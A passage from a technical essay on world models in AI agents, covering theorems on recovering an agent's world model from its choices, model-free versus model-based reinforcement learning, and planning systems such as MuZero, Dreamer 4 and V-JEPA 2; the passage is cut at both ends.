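In the simplified method, an agent chooses between trying for a run of successes and trying for a run of failures. Suppose a ball-throwing robot scores on 30% of its throws and always chooses the likelier goal. It will choose missing three times in a row (34.3%) over scoring once (30%), but it will choose scoring once over missing four times in a row (24.0%). Those two choices alone show that P, the probability of scoring on a single throw, is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

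The average error in the recovered probabilities fell as the agents gained experience and as the goals became deeper:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of about 100, deeper goals hardly improved the recovered model, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned. At every depth the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem provided no guarantee for these agents. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance can be enough.

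These agents chose by planning with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices when the agent is known to have one. It does not test whether model-free learning produces agents with hidden models. The argument that it does relies on the proof, which applies only to agents that are competent enough.

### Agents with uneven abilities

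Few agents could be equally reliable at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed limit short of 1 at every goal depth, because small shortcomings multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on one step, and makes the same mistake each time, does only 0.7% as well as possible on a goal that needs the step 500 times. Under the original bound, an observer can recover the world model as accurately as they want if the goals are deep enough, but an imperfect agent of this kind cannot meet the bound's condition at every depth.

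Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. An agent that shops online must know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be quite wrong about pages it never uses. They show that, for a perfect agent and goals with 50 tries, the error in a single transition probability is at most about 0.01, whereas the general bound of Richens and colleagues allows 0.07 when P is 0.5. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the limit rises to about 0.04. But their procedure certifies a transition only by comparing the agent's choices with the true probability, which the observer must already know. It can therefore be used to check whether an agent understands a known trouble spot, but it is of little use for exploring an unknown environment.

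*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the guarantee for every goal with an average over a set of test goals. The error in the recovered model is then also an average. It shrinks as the number of tries grows, until only a part proportional to the agent's average shortfall remains. This fits the 20-state experiment better than the original theorem does, but the average error can be low even when the model is badly wrong about one important transition.

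### Agents that toss coins

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents, which is an important restriction. Suppose the ball-throwing robot tosses a coin to decide which button to press. Exactly one of the two conditions will be true, so the robot succeeds half the time whatever P is. The best possible robot can succeed at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tossing robot's failure rate on these goals is never above 0.5, even though it knows nothing about its throws.

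Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices, provided that their failure rate δ is below 0.5. With 50 tries and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one with δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.5 the method stops working, because the agent might be choosing by coin toss. The earlier table's figure of 0.32 for δ = 0.9 therefore holds only if the agent never randomises.

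Cifuentes also proves that an observer can recover the model from choices between two sequences, such as a run of successes and a run of failures. The original goals allow many sequences at once. For example, a robot can score exactly three times in ten throws in 120 different orders. The simpler goals also give a better guarantee, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

### Agents that cannot see everything

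Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds when the agent cannot observe the state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the line and throw the ball the required number of times, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Wandering is therefore an optimal way to carry out either option. The agent's only informed decision is which button to choose at the start, and for that it needs to know P and do some arithmetic.

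As Cifuentes points out, this result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, an agent that saw every state as the same could perform perfectly while knowing nothing. Rewarding agents for finishing quickly might also invalidate the result, since wandering would no longer be optimal.

Nayebi avoids the difficulty by testing predictions about observations. The agent bets on whether it will observe a particular event after a given series of actions. If the event has a probability of 0.8, the best bet wins 80% of the time. An agent that bets the wrong way a quarter of the time wins 65%, a shortfall of about 19% relative to the best. If the probability is 0.51, an agent that always bets the wrong way has a shortfall of only about 4%. An agent with a low average shortfall must therefore bet correctly when one outcome is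 much more likely, but it may still bet the wrong way when the odds are close to even.

Such bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half, because the agent should bet the same way at 0.6 as at 0.9. To recover the number, an observer can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds. With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at most 0.05. If the agent falls short of perfect by 1% on average, the error could be 0.15. The method works even when the event is just one step away, which supports the idea that varied comparisons matter more than a long horizon.

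### What an agent has to remember

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that must act in several versions of an environment without knowing which one they are in. If two versions require different actions in the same state, an agent that performs close enough to optimally in both must reach that state with a different memory in each. Its choice depends only on its memory and its goal, so with the same memory it would behave the same way in both versions, which would be wrong in one of them.

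They illustrated this with a simple maze in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether it should go to the upper or the lower end, but in one of the two versions its vertical controls work in reverse. To find out which version it is in, it has to try a control and see what happens. The results, averaged over eight training runs, were:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
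| Remembers the last three steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network that sees states | 75% |
| Recurrent network that sees states and its own actions | 78% |
| No memory, but knows the version | 100% |

A recurrent network carries information forward from one step to the next. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always committing to one direction, because it often dithered at the fork. Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify which version an agent was in from its internal activity. On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent. After an agent had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory, but still at chance for the one without.

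Distinguishing two versions takes only one bit, far less than a world model. Yamin and colleagues have a second theorem that recovers transition probabilities from memory, but it assumes that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of a rich set of extra goals. They define these goals so that their values are predictions about the next state, so the assumption comes close to the conclusion. The experiment provides some independent support. A program that read the first recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result.

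### How much one goal reveals

These theorems about recovering probabilities all rely on many goals or many bets. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask what an observer can learn from the optimal policy for a single goal. Their agent maximises a reward over time, and the reward depends on the state it is in. The observer begins by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal. This gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions.

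The argument has four steps:

1. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies.
2. Exact ties are so rare that almost every environment has a single best policy.
3. Take any two policies and an environment where the first is best. In each state where they choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. The second policy is now best. Swapping pairs up the environments one to one, so each policy is best in an equal share of them.
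4. Learning which policy is best therefore leaves one part in mⁿ of the possible environments, a gain of log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action must sum to 1. Recording them to one decimal place could take about 6,300 bits. An agent that is perfect at one task may therefore contain very little information about its environment, as in the thermostat example.

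The figure of 46 bits does not depend on which states are rewarding, as long as some are more rewarding than others. It holds even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided that it might start in any state. This is compatible with the finding that agents with immediate goals need no world model, because the two results measure different things. For example, learning that overarm throws score at least as often as underarm ones provides information, since it makes it more likely that overarm throws are good, but it does not rule out any particular probability of scoring.

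A policy of doing the same thing in every state also carries 46 bits, because an observer who knows that the policy is optimal learns that no other action would be better in any state. This is why a constant response can count as a model of the system, which seemed absurd in Conant and Ashby's theorem. The information comes from the policy together with the knowledge that it is optimal. An observer of the ball-throwing robot likewise needs to know that it is competent, because an incompetent robot's choices would also give a value for P, but probably the wrong one.

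### When the environment changes

An agent may face new surroundings as well as new goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. The agent in this theorem knows which change has taken place, whereas the agents in the maze had to work it out.

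An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes of this kind than to pursue new goals. Richens and colleagues show this with two features of the state that influence each other within a single step. Suppose a smoke detector and an alarm bell always come on together. The transition function gives the probability that both will be on after each action, which is all an agent needs to pursue any goal that involves them. But the agent can't tell from this function whether the detector sets off the bell or the bell sets off the detector. It needs to know which if it must keep working after someone disconnects one of them.

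The transition function contains some causal knowledge because it describes interventions. But Nayebi shows that it generally doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. In this respect, a perfect agent is like the hospital that knows how a drug affects a population but not which of its patients the drug would have saved.

### Containing a model and using one

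Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. Suppose the robot has a printed list that gives the right button for every value of r. An observer could recover P from the list, although the robot never predicts how a throw will turn out. The list counts as a world model in the broad sense, since someone could use it to make predictions. But the robot might be unable to handle a goal that is not on the list.

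Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple tasks well could give an agent enough knowledge, in principle, to perform any task. Their theorem supports the claim that the agent could have this knowledge, but using it is a separate ability. Agents with an exact simulator of their environment have often made no better choices than agents without one.

The recovered model is also only a table of probabilities. Its entries are laws in the modest sense, because they hold when the agent acts, but an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without knowing any general principle that explains them. In an environment with too many states for a table, a competent agent would presumably need a more compact model, but the theorem does not determine its form.

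Harwood and colleagues also find the goals unnatural, and hardly anyone does need a robot that can score at most three times in ten throws. Each goal is in effect a question about whether P is above or below some value. A robot could be excellent at housework but bad at answering such questions, and the theorem would then not apply to it. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition, and that many other sets would probably work. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the tasks people actually give to machines include such a set. Nayebi concludes more cautiously that different tasks require different knowledge, and that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

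### Beliefs that need not be true

An older type of theorem also derives an agent's view of the world from its choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, they choose as if maximising expected utility. The preferences determine a probability for each event and, apart from the choice of scale, a utility for each result.

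Suppose a gambler who cares only about average winnings will pay up to £9 for a ticket that pays £10 if a certain horse wins. Using Savage's method, we would infer that the gambler believes the horse has a 0.9 probability of winning, even if the horse is lame. The theorem does not show that this belief is true. Richens and colleagues add that one can fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random.

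Their own theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the probabilities it recovers must be close to the real ones. It also needs less information, because it uses only the agent's first choice, whereas Savage requires a complete ranking of the options. If one assumes instead that the agent does well according to its own world model, the same questions recover that model, whether or not it is accurate.

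### Tests that assume their answer

Richens and colleagues warn that some tests for a world model risk circular reasoning. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often find a signal that seems to represent some feature of the world, alter it, and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring this consistency is much the same as assuming that the network performs well when its circumstances change. By the 2024 theorem, an agent that performs well across enough changes already has a causal world model.

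The warning is fair if researchers assume the network will respond sensibly, but it is weaker if they discover that it does. For example, when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened a signal inside the taxi network, its performance improved, though it might not have.

The method of asking an agent about its goals has a similar difficulty in practice. To check the agent's failure rate, an observer has to know the best possible success rate for each goal, which depends on the probabilities the observer is trying to recover. The proof is not circular, because it only establishes what must be true of an agent if it is competent. But an observer who knows nothing about the robot's throws must either assume it is competent or let it throw the ball and count how often it scores.

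## Learning values, learning a model, and planning with it

The theorems about recovering world models apply to agents that are already competent. An agent usually becomes competent through *reinforcement learning*, or learning from rewards by trial and error. It can learn what its actions lead to and use that to work out which action is best, or it can use model-free learning and learn only how much reward follows each action. The difference between these two methods matters most when something changes.

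### Two learners in a maze

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two doors. The left room holds a reward of 1 and the right room a reward of 2. The robot chooses a door, takes the reward and starts again in the hall.

*Q-learning*, a common model-free method, stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the total reward that will follow. After every step the robot corrects it:

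Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max picks out the highest stored value there. The learning rate α determines how far the old number moves towards the new evidence, and γ determines how much later rewards count. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, with every value starting at zero. On the first trip through the right door, the door's value stays at 0, because the room behind it still has a value of 0. Taking the reward then raises the room's value to 1. On the second trip the door's value rises to 0.5 and the room's to 1.5. After many trips to both rooms, the values settle at 1 for the left door and 2 for the right.

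A model-based robot instead stores which room each door leads to and what reward each room holds. To choose a door, it adds up the rewards along each route. It also gets 1 and 2, so both robots go right.

Now someone tells both robots that the left reward has gone up to 3. The model-based robot replaces one number, recalculates and goes left on its next trip. The Q-learning robot keeps going right, because its method changes a value only after the robot has taken the action. Someone could correct its values by hand, but would have to know which of them depend on the left room, and that requires a model of the maze. Otherwise the values stay wrong until the robot visits the left room again, and one visit is not enough:

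| Visits since the change | Value of the left door | Value of taking the left reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 2.375 | 2.875 |

The door's value lags because the robot updates it on entering the room, before it takes the reward. The left door's value exceeds the right door's only on the fourth visit. If the robot chooses a door at random on one trip in ten and otherwise goes right, it will need about 60 trips to make even the first three visits. A learning rate of 1 would reduce the four visits to two, but the values would jump whenever rewards varied by chance.

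Model-free learning therefore stores summaries of past consequences instead of predicting new ones. A Q-value does estimate future reward, but it assumes that the future will resemble the experience it came from. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes the contrast in terms of an average over possible next states. A model-free learner estimates this average from samples, while a model-based learner calculates it from the rewards and transition probabilities it has learned. The stored summary is faster to use because the Q-learning robot only has to compare two numbers to choose a door.

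### Learning from imagined experience

An agent can also use a model to keep its stored values up to date. Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, does this in a loop:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It updates the stored value of that action, as in Q-learning.
3. It updates its model with what it has just observed.
4. It imagines some experience. It picks a state and an action from its past, uses the model to predict the result, and updates the stored value as if this had really happened. It repeats this step many times.
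5. It chooses its next action from the updated values, and the loop starts again.

In the maze, a Dyna robot adds the new reward to its model after one visit to the left room following the change. Three imagined trips then replace the second, third and fourth visits in the table. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* presents Dyna as the translation of Craik's small-scale models into modern reinforcement learning. Dyna's weakness is that it treats imagined experience as real, so any mistake in the model passes into the stored values.

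Later systems replaced the tables with neural networks. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, planned with the exact rules of each game. Its successor, MuZero, performed as well using a model it learned. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*. The second predicts the reward and the next latent state from a latent state and an action. The third uses a latent state to estimate how much reward will follow and which actions look promising.

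MuZero plans by simulating many sequences of actions from its present position. At each point in a simulation, it follows the action a with the highest score:

Q(a) + c π(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a, and π(a) is the network's initial estimate of how likely a is to be the right choice. N is the number of earlier simulations that reached this point, n(a) is the number that then took a, and c is a weight. The search therefore favors actions that have done well, look promising or have had few trials. When a simulation reaches a new position, MuZero uses its estimate of the reward to come instead of playing to the end. After the simulations, it usually makes the move it simulated most often. Training corrects the model's predictions of rewards, values and good moves, but the model never has to predict what the next board or screen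 will look like.

The Dreamer systems learn a model from recorded experience, use it to predict what would follow from recorded situations, and train a policy on those predictions. They then act with that policy and record more experience. Unlike Dyna, they train the policy only on predicted experience, and unlike MuZero, they do not search before each move. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the third version, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. Collecting diamonds involves making a series of tools and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer agent in the test found diamonds within 100 million steps. The system's internal representation depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on learning to predict rewards.

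### Models that are right only about value

MuZero's success suggests that a model can leave out a great deal. Grimm and colleagues made this precise with the idea of *value equivalence*. To evaluate a policy, a planner repeatedly calculates the average of

r + γv(s′)

where v(s′) is the value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions v, if they always produce the same average for everything in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and values would get the same results from either model.

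Suppose a parcel sent by one route arrives early half the time and late half the time. An early arrival is worth 10, an on-time one 5 and a late one 0. A model that always predicts an on-time arrival is wrong about every trip, but it gives the correct expected value of 5.

The error matters as soon as the goal changes. If a new customer pays 10 for early arrivals and nothing for punctual or late ones, the route is still worth 5, but the model gives it a value of 0. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both customers. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, fewer models qualify as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions whose rewards are already known, five suitably different policies and 20 suitably different value functions are enough. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' finding that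 an agent needs an accurate model if it must pursue many goals, while an agent with one goal needs much less.

An agent with limited memory may do better if it doesn't try to predict everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that a small model trained to match the observed transitions as closely as possible can get values wrong, even when another model of the same size could get them all right. The trained model may use its capacity on details that don't affect any plan.

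*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training as approaching value equivalence. Jinke He and colleagues tested how close it gets on a pole-balancing task, a simulated moon landing and the video game Breakout. The model's predictions of total reward were almost exact over very short runs but got worse over longer ones, even for the agent's own policy. They were worse still for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In the first two tasks, early versions of the model also misjudged the better policies that the agent learned later.

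The team then removed the network's first guess π(a) from the search, so that MuZero considered all actions equally. Without it, planning with the learned model failed completely in the moon landing and Breakout. The team had also removed MuZero's estimates of later reward to isolate the model's contribution, so the full system would probably have done better. Still, the first guess seems both to save time and to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

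### Planners that find their model's mistakes

An unrestricted search tends to find actions that the model overrates, a problem known as *model exploitation*. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear about 2.5 better than it is. With 10,000 plans the gap rises to about 3.9, although the chosen plan is no better. Choosing the highest estimate is enough to cause this, because it favours plans that the model overestimates.

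Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, compared a planner's predicted results with the real ones in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot. The planner started with random actions and adjusted them step by step to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. They also carried out the actions from the same starting point to see the real result. Over the first 10 adjustments, the real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling, and the gap between the two had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

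The same model could still compare plans from other sources. The researchers gave it eight plans at a time and checked how often it picked the one that really worked best, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance:

| Source of the eight plans | Model picked the best | Average gap between real and predicted error | Real error of the plan it picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search using the model | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
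| Recorded actions from similar positions | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A generator trained on recordings and given the goal | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model did no better than chance at comparing plans that the search had already adjusted to score well under the model's predictions. It compared recorded actions best, but few of them led towards the goal. The generator's plans were familiar enough for the model to compare and were aimed at the goal. When the model was used only to choose among 100 of them, the real error averaged 20.2, lower than at any measured stage of the search.

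A bad plan can result from exploitation or from the planner never trying a good one. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, distinguished these causes by having the model score a plan known to work. If that plan scored higher than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault. Otherwise, the model's scoring was. In a task where a T-shaped block must be pushed into position, the search was at fault in 17 of 20 failures. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the working plan never scored highest.

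The Metaworld planner scored each plan by how closely its predicted result resembled a picture of the goal. Jia and colleagues checked whether this measure was itself the problem. It ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time when applied to real results, but only 54% of the time when applied to the model's predictions, where chance would give 50%. The measure could therefore identify success from real results, but not reliably from predicted ones. Making the block-pushing model less precise turned many of its search failures into scoring failures, so the cause of failure depends on the model as well as the task.

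A search four times as large improved real results only where the search had been the problem. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, a robot succeeded 127 times by carrying out the average of the 30 most similar recorded demonstrations, without using the model. When it used the model to choose among demonstrations, it succeeded at most 87 times.

### Keeping plans within the model's competence

One remedy is to simulate only a few steps, so that errors build up less. The planner then needs another way to account for later consequences, such as MuZero's estimate of future reward.

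An agent can also replan, which means carrying out only the beginning of its plan, observing what happens and planning again. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared this with planning once, using the same world model. Replanning raised the success rate from 75.0% to 85.4% in a maze, from 61.8% to 68.8% at block-pushing, and from 64.6% to 72.9% at getting past a wall. With a much smaller search, the gain at block-pushing was larger, from 16.7% to 41.0%. Replanning cannot undo an irreversible first step, such as driving onto ice that will not hold the vehicle.

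The planner can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's predicted value. Suppose five models, trained separately, all predict that plan A is worth 8, while their predictions for plan B are 2, 20, 5, 14 and 9. Plan B has the higher average, 10, but subtracting the standard deviation of its predictions, about 6.4, leaves 3.6, so the planner chooses A. The penalty works only if the models' predictions differ where they are wrong, and models trained on the same data may make the same errors. The penalty also discourages the agent from trying unfamiliar actions that might be better.

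These remedies restrict the planner, but better training data can improve the model itself. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) trained a model on pairs of different actions taken from the same starting state, so that it learned directly how their consequences differ. Planning success rose from 66% to 80% on a task with a cube, from 92% to 94% on block-pushing, and from 86% to 100% on two-room navigation. On the navigation task, however, another part of the method reached 100% without the paired actions.

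### Practising in an imagined Minecraft

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used a large world model to build Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft without playing it during training. They trained a network with 2 billion parameters on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing the game.

In the first phase of training, the network learned to predict the next video frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions. In the second, it learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would be rewarded for completing a task. In the third, it improved its policy by practising inside its own predictions, with a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. The penalty limits model exploitation, just as MuZero's first guess does.

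In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found diamonds in only 0.7% of games, or about seven, but no agent had found any before by learning from recordings alone. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model that handles images and language, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after being trained to imitate the same players.

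To test Dreamer 4's world model separately, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. It seems to have predicted what players usually do next instead of what this player's actions would cause. Dreamer 4's world model has a context of only 9.6 seconds, so it cannot reliably keep track of anything out of sight for longer.

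Dreamer 4 learned mostly from watching video. The researchers trained one version on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. Its predictions of the effects of actions gained 85% of the benefit of full action data on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. In another test, they provided actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. The model still gained about three quarters of the benefit in two other worlds, full of lava and black towers, that it had seen only in videos without actions. Some data on interventions is still necessary, but a small amount can provide much of the benefit if the same actions work similarly elsewhere.

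### Planning for a robot arm

Meta's V-JEPA 2 plans each action when it is needed. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a network first learned from about 22 million videos and images by predicting latent descriptions of hidden parts of videos instead of their pixels. The researchers then froze that network and trained a second one, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, to predict how an arm's movements would change the description. The recordings did not indicate what the robot was trying to do or whether it succeeded.

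A person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The planner generates hundreds of random movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted descriptions are closest to the goal's. It generates new movements similar to the ones it kept and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out one movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a system that imitates recorded behaviour:

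| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

Planning took about 16 seconds per action. A planner based on Cosmos, which generates video, took four minutes per action and never picked up an object and put it elsewhere. Both systems planned only one action ahead in that comparison. For the last two tasks in the table, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the cup in the gripper, so the system did not have to work out the order of the steps. The researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

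*DexLatentWorld* (November 2026) extends this approach to new equipment, using a world model to plan for simulated grippers absent from its training data. The system succeeded in all ten trials of stacking cubes and all ten of moving a milk carton, though the gripper was already holding the object when each trial began. It succeeded in eight of ten trials of pushing a cube, and in five of ten when the gripper had to get behind a puck before pushing it.

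World models can also work in text. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), one network predicts what a language agent would observe after each possible action, and another estimates how valuable that situation would be. In one example from a game, the first network correctly predicted that mixing the contents of a bowl would make orange paint, and that the game would reject another command. The second network addresses a problem found by Chen and Chen, whose agents knew the next state but still chose badly.

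These results cover a narrow range of tasks. V-JEPA 2 belongs to a broader class of latent-prediction models called JEPA world models. According to *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026), researchers test how well these models plan mainly on block-pushing and two simple navigation tasks.

### A model-free agent that plans

Of the agents discussed so far, only those with an explicit model planned. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that an agent trained without one had also learned to plan. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to look ahead.

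Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They looked for signs of planning in the network's internal activity. From that activity, one simple classifier could predict whether the agent would later step onto a given square of the board, and from which direction. Another could predict whether the agent would push a box off that square, and in which direction. Both did far better than classifiers given only the board. Together, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

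As the network worked, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. The network sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built puzzles with a short and a long solution. They altered the network's activity to remove the short route and suggest the start of the long one. When they altered the last layer, the agent itself took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random alterations of similar size. It pushed a box along the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random alterations.

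This is strong evidence that the routes guide the agent's behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates them by predicting consequences is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent replaced a bad route with a better one. The network's design also helped, since its internal grid matched the board and it could do several rounds of calculation before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

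"Model-free" therefore describes how people build and train an agent, and does not rule out a model inside it. The Q-learning robot in the maze cannot contain one because it stores only a table of values, but a large network can. The Sokoban agent is an example of what Richens and colleagues' theorem predicts, though its known predictions are mostly about its own planned moves. Nobody has extracted from it a full account of what every possible action would cause. It can adjust to a new wall because the wall appears on the board, but nobody could tell it that one target is now worth more, because the board is its only input.

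### What should a world model predict?

Researchers disagree about what a world model should learn to predict. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that it should predict latent descriptions, as V-JEPA 2 does, because predicting every pixel wastes effort on irrelevant detail. In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) reply that a model should learn by predicting what the agent will observe. They see the model's purpose as simulating "all actionable possibilities of the real world", including social and mental ones, so they also want it to learn from text.

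Their main objection is that a latent model can reach zero error without learning anything, by giving every image the same description and always predicting that description. A model that has to reproduce the images cannot do this, because one fixed output cannot match two different images. They also prove that if a model can translate accurately between images and descriptions, predicting the images well guarantees predicting the descriptions well. The reverse does not hold, so a latent model may miss something important without this raising its error.

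The first problem is avoidable. V-JEPA 2 compares its predictions with descriptions from a copy of its own network that changes slowly and that training does not adjust directly. Its descriptions were good enough to guide a robot. Jia and colleagues' Metaworld results also suggest that latent descriptions can keep the information that matters. The descriptions of actual outcomes distinguished success from failure very well, and the errors came from predicting those descriptions.

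The second problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that a designer may not know which plans the agent will need. Under value equivalence, leaving out detail is a fault only if some plan depends on it. A model that ignores small changes in colour might be ideal for stacking cubes but useless for sorting fruit by ripeness.

Xing and colleagues also disagree with LeCun about how to use a model. Searching before every action is slow, and in practice the search rarely extends more than about 20 steps ahead. They prefer to train a policy on imagined experience, as Dreamer does, so that the agent can act quickly and consider distant rewards. But such a policy has some of the Q-learning robot's weakness. If the rewards change, the agent has to practise again before its behaviour changes, whereas a planner only has to recalculate. Xing and colleagues accept that an agent can use both methods.

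*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* takes a third position. It defines a world model as a compressed account of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with limited computing power. It puts understanding before prediction, so a model should represent what is happening and why, and use predictions to test and refine that representation. It agrees with LeCun that reproducing pixels is not the goal, but recommends reproducing them to find out what the compressed description has lost. Fei-Fei Li classifies world models by whether they produce images, future states or actions. The paper objects that a single model could produce all three, so the classification does not settle what the model should contain.

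Others define a world model by its contents. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants a world model to include lasting representations of particular things that the system can update. By that standard, the model-based robot in the maze has a very small world model, since it could replace a single fact about the left room without changing the rest.

This dispute is partly about words, because nearly everyone wants a model that can predict the effects of actions. The practical disagreement is about which training method produces the best choices, and experiments can help settle it. V-JEPA 2's advantage over Cosmos is evidence for latent prediction on simple robot tasks, while Dreamer 4, which learns its descriptions by reconstructing images, has the more impressive record over long sequences of actions. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the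 same long task with the same data.

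## What a learned model still has to be given

MuZero and Dreamer 4 learned models of their games that were good enough to act on, although nobody had written the games' laws into them. This suggests that learning removes the need to know a system's laws. On a rival view, learning only replaces that need with another, because a learner has to start with something that leads it to the right laws.

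### Nobody wrote the laws in

The history of machine learning strongly supports the first view. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the example of computer vision in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Programs once recognised objects using features that engineers had designed by hand. Neural networks did far better with much less built in, mainly the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Networks with even less built in have since largely replaced them. In 2019 Richard Sutton concluded more generally that building people's ideas about how they think into AI systems does not work in the long run.

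Some of the orbit networks learned to represent a force that nobody had specified, but they did this best when researchers limited how many past positions the networks received.

### A crossing nobody has tried

The case for relocation starts from the fact that the same data always fit more than one model. Suppose the courier sorts crossings by the van's load and the thickness of the ice. That makes four kinds of crossing, and the courier has tried three:

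| Load | Ice | Result | Rule A: the bridge always holds | Rule B: it fails under a heavy load on thin ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Thick | held | holds | holds |
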